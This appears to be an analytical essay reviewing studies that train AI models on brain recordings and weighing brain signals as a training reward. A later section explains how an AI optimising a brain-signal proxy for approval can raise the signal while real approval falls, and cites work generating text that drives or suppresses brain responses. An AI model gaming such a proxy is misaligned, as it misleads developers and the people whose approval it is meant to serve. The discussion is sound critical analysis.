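In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three kinds of speech model on fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom had listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They tuned the models separately for each person. The tuned models got better at predicting activity in the brain's language areas and at several speech tasks. They outperformed models tuned on shuffled recordings and models tuned on the internal activity of a larger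 speech model. More training on the audio alone did little to improve performance on the tasks.

Neither scrambled brain data nor extra audio worked as well as brain-tuning. Moussa and colleagues had more success using the internal activity of two text models as the target, which improved the speech models on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most.

Moussa and Toneva (2025) made that comparison more closely in a follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They trained each model on brain recordings from three people at once, about 16 hours from each, and tested it on people whose recordings were not used in training. The tuned models needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original models did at their best. With all the data, alignment rose by up to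 50%. It also rose for 16 people in a different experiment who had listened to a different story. Training on extra audio did not raise alignment, and tuning on the text model Llama 2 raised it less than brain-tuning did.

The results on ordinary tasks were less favourable to brain data. With more recordings, the brain-tuned models caught up with the ones tuned on Llama 2, but did not clearly pass them. Scanning three people for 16 hours each while they listened would cost roughly $48,000 at $1,000 an hour, while Llama 2 is free to download.

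These two tasks were to identify which of 39 speech sounds occurred in a clip and which of three types of test sentence a clip contained. Moussa and Toneva call the tasks semantic, or dependent on meaning, because training on text models helps with them, but improving at them is very different from improving in judgement.

### Making language models less brain-like

If brain-like processing helps a language model, removing it should make the model worse. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this on three small text models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They used fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show.

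The researchers trained each model towards two goals. One was to keep predicting words, as language models normally do. The other was the reverse of brain-tuning. They kept training the map to predict brain activity better, but trained the model to change its internal activity so that those predictions got worse. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models the same way, but with the brain images in shuffled order. They kept only pairs, with one copy from each procedure, that predicted words about equally well but differed in brain alignment.

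On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost alignment did worse overall than the ones trained on shuffled images. The differences were not statistically significant when averaged within each area of language, such as grammar or meaning, and the results were weaker for GPT-2 than for the other two models. Merlin and Toneva also counted how often one model significantly beat the other, which does not measure the size of the difference.

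One study concludes that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but there is a simpler explanation for its results. If people's brains respond differently to nouns and verbs, then training a model to remove everything that helps predict brain activity will also remove information about nouns and verbs, and the model will do worse on grammar tests. Researchers would get the same result if they used a dictionary to identify and remove that information, without scanning anyone. Comparing against training with shuffled brain images cannot rule this out, because those images contain no information about the text for the training to remove. A better comparison would remove a similar amount of information about the text, but choose information with no particular connection to brain activity.

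Merlin and Toneva also tuned models in the usual direction, towards the brain. These brain-tuned models performed better than the models trained on shuffled images in every setting, but the shuffled models had gone through the reversed procedure, which may have damaged them, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of real recordings. The brain-tuned models performed better than the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings but worse in some.

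### Logic problems and moral judgements

In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) studied reasoning using existing fMRI recordings of ten adults who had solved 70 logic problems. Some problems were about invented things, such as "If all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, is Ken pink?" The adults were right 86% of the time on average, and ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters scored between 71% and 97%.

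The method uses problems that a model got wrong and a person got right. Researchers first fit a map from the model's internal activity to that person's brain activity. They then calculate which change in the model's activity would bring the predicted brain response closer to the recorded one, and push the model in that direction.

With this method, Xiao and colleagues corrected every wrong answer from six of the models. The task made this easier, because the only possible answers were "True" and "False", so any push that changed a wrong answer also corrected it. The program also checked the answer every few steps and stopped as soon as it was right. When the researchers applied similar pushes to answers that were already right, the largest pushes made about 38% of them wrong. When they allowed only small pushes, real recordings corrected more answers than random numbers did, so the recordings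 did help.

Fine-tuning is a better test because it shows whether a model improves on new problems. Xiao and colleagues trained one version of each of ten models on the correct answers alone and another on the correct answers plus the brain data. Adding the brain data raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points across the models.

The paper's headline figure of 13 percentage points comes from a single model, Mistral-7B, on a type of logic that was not in the training problems. It is the difference between the best of five runs with brain data (83.7%) and the best of five without (70.5%). Picking the best run favours whichever method's results vary more, so comparing averages is more reliable.

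Replacing the recordings with random numbers still achieved part of the gain over training with answers alone. Some of the researchers' choices may have helped the real recordings. For example, for three of the models they left out three of the ten participants because those participants' data had worked poorly in the earlier experiment.

They also tested extra text by giving Mistral-7B up to 192 more logic problems with answers, and brain data still helped at every amount. But a computer can generate thousands of such problems at almost no cost, so 192 is a small number to compare with. A stronger AI model's internal activity would also be useful to try as the target, since it matched brain data in the speech experiments.

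Brain data would be most valuable for judgements that, unlike logic problems, have no correct answer that a computer can check. One team tried to improve the moral reasoning of four language models by fine-tuning them on fMRI recordings of people reading short stories about harmful or offensive acts, some intentional and some accidental. They then tested the models on a standard set of questions about everyday morality.

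On the whole, the models did no better than models trained only on the moral questions. One improved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The training also didn't make the models better at predicting brain activity, so the experiment can't show whether a more brain-like model would have judged better. The people in the scanner had also rated each act on a four-point scale. If a later attempt succeeds, researchers should check whether training on those ratings works just as well.

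### Broad categories and human choices

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, tried to make image models group things more as people do. Their method trains a model to match the distances between things in people's brain activity, rather than to predict each brain signal. For example, an image model might represent a swan as close to a boat, because photographs of both tend to show water. If the swan is closer to an owl in people's brain activity, training moves the model's representations of the two birds closer together. The model is then more likely to classify an owl correctly after being told that a swan is a bird.

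The recordings came from three people who had looked at 1,200 photographs of 150 kinds of object. Chen and colleagues tested the models on 50 other kinds. In one test, which was to pick the odd one out of three pictures, the models' choices matched people's 43.7% of the time before training and 49.9% afterwards. Guessing would give 33.3%. The models also became better at sorting new objects into broad groups such as "bird" and "clothing" after a single example. Chen and colleagues call these groups abstract concepts, though they are much less abstract than fairness or consent.

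Making a model larger did not produce the same improvement. When the researchers replaced a small version of the image model DINOv2 with one about 14 times as large, accuracy on specific objects rose from 75% to 86%, but accuracy on the broad groups fell from 54% to 53%.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the brain recordings, because the main comparisons are between models with and without the whole training procedure. That procedure also used about 207,000 ordinary photographs and labels showing which pictures had the same kind of object. A fairer comparison would keep the photographs and labels but shuffle the brain responses among the objects, so that the response to swans was paired with socks, for example. Another would replace the distances taken from brain responses with distances from a dictionary that groups words by meaning.

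People's choices are an even more obvious alternative, because researchers who want a model to group things as people do can ask people how they group them. The odd-one-out test used 4.7 million choices by more than 12,000 people, and Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that directly brought models closer to such choices.

In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a model trained on human behaviour rather than brain recordings. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on written descriptions of more than 10 million choices, made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the original Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also predicted them better than the models psychologists had designed for that experiment.

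Centaur's internal activity also became better at predicting fMRI recordings, although its training included none. A model can therefore become more brain-like by learning from what people do. This does not prove that behaviour is a better source of training data than brain recordings, since nobody has trained one model on 10 million choices and another on an equally expensive set of recordings and compared the results. Centaur learned to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, rather than to make good ones.

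An instruction alone can change which brain regions a language model matches best. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, turned language models into specialists in one of six areas, such as numbers or social life, either by telling them to focus on that area or by fine-tuning them on text about it. Each specialist tended to be relatively better than the others at predicting activity in the brain regions associated with its own subject. Irrelevant instructions, such as being an expert on zebra stripes, did not have this effect. Specialising the models hardly changed their overall alignment with the brain.

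### Donoso's list of weaknesses

Donoso begins the case for brain data by sorting the weaknesses of current models into four levels and suggesting brain signals that might help with each.

| Level | Weakness | Signals that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Small changes or new contexts disrupt what a model recognises | Activity in visual, auditory and touch areas |
| Valuation | Models match human preferences imperfectly, especially in new or unclear situations | Signals of reward, value and confidence |
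| Execution | Models struggle with reasoning and planning on unfamiliar tasks | Prefrontal signals about which rule to follow and when to switch |
| Integration | Models have shallow concepts and state falsehoods that sound plausible | Activity linked to language, concepts and understanding other people |

Donoso suggests that these weaknesses arise at least partly because text, labels and ratings capture only the surface of human thought. For execution, Donoso proposes "chain of thought from human brain". A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers would record people's brain activity as they solve problems and look for signals of how reliable their current approach seems to them. A model could learn from these signals when to continue, when to try another approach and when to solve a smaller problem first. Donoso acknowledges that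 people may think about a hard problem for days but can stay in a scanner only briefly. The paper presents this as a framework and does not test it.

Since then, models have improved greatly on at least one measure of execution. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether a system can cope with unfamiliar environments. At launch, people could solve every environment and the best models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

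No developer has reported using brain recordings to train such a model. If ordinary data were too superficial to support reasoning about unfamiliar problems, we would not expect models trained without brain recordings to improve this fast.

Other weaknesses on Donoso's list remain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and small changes to a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

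AI models' research judgement is also still weak. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

These results show that Donoso is right about some of the symptoms, but not that missing brain data causes them. A model might misread pictures because it receives them at too low a resolution, or because its training included too few questions about fine detail. Brain data is more promising for perception, since Chen and colleagues improved image models, though these were small by current standards. No study has yet shown that brain data fixes poor perception or poor research judgement in a leading model. For research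 judgement, it is not even clear which few hours of a scientist's brain activity to record.

### Whether an AI model should resemble a brain

Brian Cheung argues in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026) that making AI more brain-like could hold it back. He considers similarity to the brain a useful sign of ability only while machines are below or near human level. Beyond that, a system that has to process information as people do may inherit their limits. His main example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, though the program had estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Cheung would judge AI by whether it achieves goals people care about, such as cures and discoveries, rather than by whether it processes information as they do.

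The example shows that good answers can lie outside what people would normally do, but it is weaker evidence that brain data would stop a model from finding them. In the logic experiments, brain data was used alongside the correct answers, and it helped even some models that were already more accurate than the average participant. Adding a small amount of brain data need not limit how well a model can perform, although training it only to imitate brain activity might well do so.

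Cheung's argument also fits some goals better than others. A Go program wins or loses regardless of what anyone thinks of its moves. But when people ask an AI to apply their own idea of a fair reply, a surprising answer is an improvement only if they would accept it after thinking it over. This is a reason to check the answer with people rather than copy their brains, as Cheung's focus on outcomes would also suggest.

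Cheung accepts that making models resemble the brain is entirely appropriate when the aim is to understand the brain. Mariya Toneva defends this use in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026). Biologists study mice and fruit flies because they can alter the animals and see what happens. Toneva proposes studying AI models in the same way, and brain-tuning them to make them better stand-ins for a human brain.

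Toneva also explains why a high alignment score can be misleading. Text models can predict activity in the auditory cortex, although they have never received any sound. They can do this because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When her team removed information about word length from a model, the model could no longer predict that activity.

The evidence for this scientific use is stronger than the evidence that brain recordings improve AI. Brain-tuned speech models predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, and they do so with much less data from each person. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that models tuned on fMRI became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, so they had evidently learned something that isn't specific to fMRI. *Brain-tuned Speech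 Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports that the order of processing inside tuned models also matches the brain's more closely.

However, a model trained to predict brain activity will get better at predicting it, so a higher score does not show that the model works as the brain does. It could have found another shortcut like word length, and researchers might not recognise it in less familiar parts of the brain. Toneva proposes looking inside the tuned model, working out which features it relies on, and removing them one at a time to see which predictions fail. Researchers could then turn a feature that matters into a hypothesis about the brain and test it on people.

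## What happens when AI optimises a brain signal

A brain signal that stands in for a person's approval is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the thing they care about. Proxies tend to become less reliable when someone tries to maximise them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in monetary policy in 1975. If a government funds schools based on exam results, for example, teachers may drill pupils on past papers, and the results will rise faster than the pupils' knowledge. Mineault and colleagues also use the term Goodhart's law for cases where AI systems earn a high reward without doing the real task.

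The law can apply to brain signals, although people can't fake them as easily as exam results. The AI system searches for whatever raises the signal, even if the person in the EEG cap is completely honest.

### A signal that partly tracks approval

Suppose a brain signal and a person's true approval of chatbot replies both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.4. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, the expected approval of a reply with signal s is

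E[approval | signal = s] = 0.4s.

If an AI writes about 450 replies and picks the one with the strongest signal, that signal will typically be about 3 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between the signal and the person's approval is 0.4, we should expect approval to be only 1.2 standard deviations above average. The rest of the signal comes from things unrelated to approval, such as noise or an unexpected word. Approval varies around 1.2 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, so there is roughly a one in ten chance that the person likes the chosen reply less than an average one.

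This is still much better than picking a reply at random, and in this model a stronger signal always means higher expected approval. The main danger is that a developer who mistakes the signal for approval will think the AI has improved by 3 when it has improved by 1.2.

### Raising the signal without the approval

A worse problem arises when the AI finds replies unlike the ones on which researchers measured the correlation. Suppose the signal responds to both approval and surprise, which are unrelated in ordinary replies:

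signal = 0.4 × approval + 0.92 × surprise.

The correlation between signal and approval is again about 0.4. But it may be much easier to write a strange reply than an excellent one. A reply with a surprise of 4 and an approval of −1 has a signal of about 3.3, so training would favour it even though people like it less than average. More training could then make the replies worse while the signal kept rising.

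Researchers have already used AI to find text that produces a chosen brain response. For *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They trained a model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network in the left hemisphere, then used it to rank about 1.8 million other sentences. Three new people read the 250 sentences with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest. Compared with ordinary sentences, the highest-ranked sentences raised the response by 85.7% and the lowest-ranked lowered it by 97.5%. In a differently designed experiment with four more people, the increase was 12.9% and the decrease was 56.6%.

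The sentences chosen to excite the network included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and those chosen to quieten it included "We were sitting on the couch". The network responded most strongly to surprising sentences that were only moderately grammatical and plausible, and slightly less to sentences with positive content. A developer who took this response as a sign of interest, and rewarded a chatbot for evoking it in readers, might end up with garbled prose, though nobody has proposed using it as a measure of approval.

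Tuckute and colleagues also edited sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. This raised the response of two people by 57% but failed to lower it, probably because the edits often produced something like a list of words, which the model had not learned to handle. The experiments did not test whether any of these sentences changed readers' opinions or preferences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that the language network is not the whole mind.

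A more recent method targets much smaller areas. Microsoft Research presented it in 2026 in *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, and *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. For each of three people, the researchers used brain recordings from 20 hours of stories to build models that predict activity in small blocks of the brain. A language model summarised the phrases predicted to activate a block most as a topic, such as "food preparation". It then wrote stories in which each paragraph was about a different block's topic. When the same people read these stories in the scanner, 41 of the 51 target blocks responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase across all 51 was about 0.2 standard deviations.

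The real responses were much weaker than the predicted ones. In the participant who read the most stories, the models predicted an average increase of 1.49 standard deviations, but the measured increase was only 0.26. For the topic of surprise, the predicted response rose by 1.38 while the real one fell by 0.14. Scanner noise and predictions too extreme for any real brain explain part of the gap. Allowing for both, Antonello and colleagues estimate that the stories achieved about a third to a half of the possible increase.

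They also tried pushing a language model's internal activity directly towards text with a higher predicted response. Moderate pushes worked for one of the two participants whose data they used. Stronger pushes made the text incoherent, and at very high settings the model often repeated a single word.

Even text that activates its target can show that researchers have misunderstood the target. One region, the parahippocampal place area, is named for its response to places. When Antonello and colleagues looked for a topic that would activate it more than two neighbouring place areas, their method suggested "unappetizing foods", and stories on that topic had the intended effect in the participant they tested. Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"* quotes a related warning from the researcher Binxu Wang that calling a cell a "cat neuron"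 because it responds to a cat is risky, since people chose the pictures used in the test. A developer who calls a signal "approval" after testing it on a few hundred ordinary replies takes a similar risk.

The participants in the Microsoft experiments only listened or read, so the results do not show whether the stories persuaded anyone. To test persuasion, researchers would need to ask people's opinions before and after they read the text. Because brain data might add nothing, they would also need to compare this text with text that an AI had optimised using only readers' stated opinions.

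Martin Schrimpf, who worked on the language network experiment, has since helped to change the choices of two macaques in a visual task by electrically stimulating their brains, using an AI model to guide the stimulation (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*). This is evidence that electrodes can influence perception, but it doesn't show any effect on preferences. Parker (2026), in *AI brings object level vision prosthetics closer to reality*, reports that making someone see a meaningful image without usable input from their eyes is still a goal. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*, Schrimpf said researchers were also far from influencing neural activity in areas such as decision-making, but he worried that policymakers don't realise what is already possible.

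Optimising a brain signal may not require recording anyone's brain. *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* (Dolan, 2026) describes an openly available tool that predicts EEG responses to pictures or text. An advertiser could try to tune an advert to such predictions, but would then be optimising a prediction of the signal, which is itself only a proxy for approval. For ordinary sentences, the predictions of Tuckute and colleagues had a correlation of 0.30 with new people's brain responses. Suppose predictions of that quality were available for the signal in the first example, and were related to approval only through the signal. Their correlation with approval would be 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. An advert 3 standard deviations above average in predicted signal would then have an expected approval only 0.36 standard deviations above average.

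### Whose brain sets the standard

Even a signal that tracked approval perfectly would track particular people's approval. The language network experiment used the average response of five people to train its model, and Tuckute and colleagues treated differences between people as noise. They estimated that these differences, together with measurement error, would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.62 with the responses of new people. It makes sense to average when studying what people's language systems have in common. But if people disagree about whether a reply is fair, the average can hide the disagreement:

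| | Signal in ten people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.2 in everyone | 0.2 |
| Reply 2 | 1 in six people, −1 in four | 0.2 |

An AI that learned only from the average would treat these replies as equally good, though four people strongly object to the second.

Language areas also respond more consistently across people than some other parts of the brain. Tuckute and colleagues estimated how reliably sentences produced the same pattern of responses in different people, where 1 is perfect. The left language network scored 0.56, while two networks involved in other kinds of high-level thought scored between 0 and 0.27, depending on the hemisphere. The short sentences may have barely engaged those two networks, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few people's responses there would represent everyone's.

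Many brain studies use very few people. Horikawa's video decoder used six, and the first brain-tuned speech models used eight. That can be enough to learn how those people's brains process videos or stories, but not what the public considers fair. Volunteers for scanning are also unusual in some ways, because they must live near a scanner, have time to lie in it and have no unsafe metal implants. EEG can include more people, but standard electrodes often make poor contact through thick, curly hair.

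Paid raters can be unrepresentative too, but adding more of them is much cheaper. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, learned from the choices of more than 60,000 people. Scanning that many people for an hour each would cost about $60 million at $1,000 an hour.

A larger sample would not settle how much weight to give experts. Suppose a chatbot clearly and reassuringly tells a patient to take two medicines together. Nine patients read the reply and their brain signals show satisfaction, while a pharmacist's signals show alarm because the combination is dangerous. The average signal is still favourable. The pharmacist should count for more on safety, but she may be no better than the patients at judging whether the reply is kind. Developers have to decide whose reactions matter for each kind of question, as they do with ratings. Choosing one admirable person as the standard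 would not avoid the problem. Mineault and colleagues note that even using Gandhi's mind as a template would raise difficult questions about identity and values.

### When the signal contradicts the person

Sometimes a person's brain signal will suggest one judgement while the person states another. The signal is worth taking seriously because raters get tired after hundreds of comparisons and may start clicking without reading. They may also praise a reply because they think their employer wants them to, or misremember how they felt about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes error responses as an attractive reward partly because they are automatic and involuntary.

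People cannot choose to withhold an involuntary reaction. If a rater wearing an EEG cap refuses to answer a question about religion, the cap can still record her reaction to the question. Agreeing to wear the cap for one purpose does not mean agreeing to every use of the recordings.

People can also correct their first reactions before they speak. A rater who notices that she trusts an answer less because of the name attached to it can set that feeling aside. If the AI learns from her first reaction, it may learn the prejudice she was trying to correct.

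Suppose a nurse reviews a chatbot's replies to patients. One reply gently explains that another round of treatment is unlikely to help. She marks it as good, but an EEG classifier reports that she is dissatisfied. Suppose also that half of all the replies meet the standard she would apply after careful thought. Her ratings match that standard 90% of the time, the classifier is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The odds that this reply meets her standard are

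(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25 to 1,

or about 69%. Her rating is still the better guide, but the chance that it is wrong has risen from 10% to 31%. If she were exhausted and her ratings were right only 75% of the time, the chance that the reply meets her standard would fall to 43%, and the classifier would be the better guide.

However, the classifier may be less informative about sad replies, so its average accuracy isn't enough to determine how much weight it deserves in a particular case. Suppose it reports dissatisfaction for 60% of the sad replies that meet her standard and 80% of those that don't. With her usual 90% accuracy, the odds that her rating is right are 9 × (0.6 / 0.8), or 6.75 to 1, which is an 87% chance.

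The simplest solution is to ask her. She might say that the news upset her, but that the reply was honest and a more cheerful one would have misled the patient. Other people can then assess her reason. Or she might admit that she skipped the last paragraph, then read it properly and correct her rating.

These calculations treat the nurse's rating only as evidence of what she thinks, but it may also be a decision. Even a perfect forecast of how someone will vote doesn't allow election officials to cast the vote for them. If the hospital has made the nurse responsible for approving replies, disagreement from a very accurate classifier is a good reason to ask her to reconsider, but not to overrule her. Someone who cannot speak or move, however, may be able to communicate a decision only through brain signals. A signal they produce on purpose, such as by silently saying "yes", more plausibly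 expresses their decision than an involuntary reaction does.

People aren't always free to say what they think, either. If the nurse approves a bad reply because she fears losing her job, her brain signal might reveal her real opinion. That could help the patients, but it could harm her if her managers saw the signal. A hospital that wants honest ratings could collect them anonymously instead.

### Safer ways to use the signal

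Defenders of brain data can use the signal alongside what people say. Donoso proposes it as a complement to ordinary training data, for a few steps where it would be especially valuable. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with true approval, a brain signal has a correlation of 0.4, and their errors are independent. The best weighted combination has a correlation of about 0.66. Choosing a reply 3 standard deviations above average on the combined score would give an expected true approval 1.97 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 using ratings alone.

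The gain is smaller if ratings and signals share errors, for example because flattery raises both. If the correlation between these errors reaches two thirds, the best weight for the signal is zero. Good weights are also hard to find. Mineault and colleagues warn that when developers add several goals together, one often dominates the others. The EEG reward did so at its highest weight in the longer robot arm experiment by Kim and colleagues.

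Using the signal to flag doubtful ratings would keep the final decision with the rater. Suppose the nurse rates 1,000 replies with her usual accuracy, and the classifier is again right 80% of the time, independently of whether she is right. It will disagree with 80 of her 100 wrong ratings and 180 of her 900 right ones. If she reconsiders those 260 replies, she could correct up to 80 mistakes. A random 260 replies would include only about 26 of her mistakes. Developers should check whether flagging replies by response time would catch nearly as many.

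Flagging is also less vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because the AI earns no reward for the signal itself. But a falsehood that convinces the nurse would not trigger an error response, so experts would still need to check a random sample of unflagged replies.

The third safeguard is the test that Donoso takes from Mineault and colleagues, that brain data should either cost less than behavioural data or reveal something behaviour cannot. Applied to some of the uses people have proposed, the test gives different answers:

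| What developers want to know | What behaviour offers | Is brain data worth collecting? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies someone prefers | A button press | No |
| How sure they are | A confidence rating or response time | Only if it adds enough to justify the cost |
| Whether they noticed a robot's mistake while their hands were busy | A spoken report, which may interrupt them | Possibly |
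| Whether someone who cannot speak or move is satisfied | Often very little | Yes, if the signal is reliable and they agree |

The second half of the test is hard to meet because researchers still need people's words and actions to check what a signal means. The best candidates are therefore things that show up in behaviour only later, such as a change of mind the next day, or only in some people.

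Passing the test also doesn't make it right to collect the data. A recording might be the only way to discover a rater's religion or her opinion of her employer, but she may have chosen not to tell anyone.
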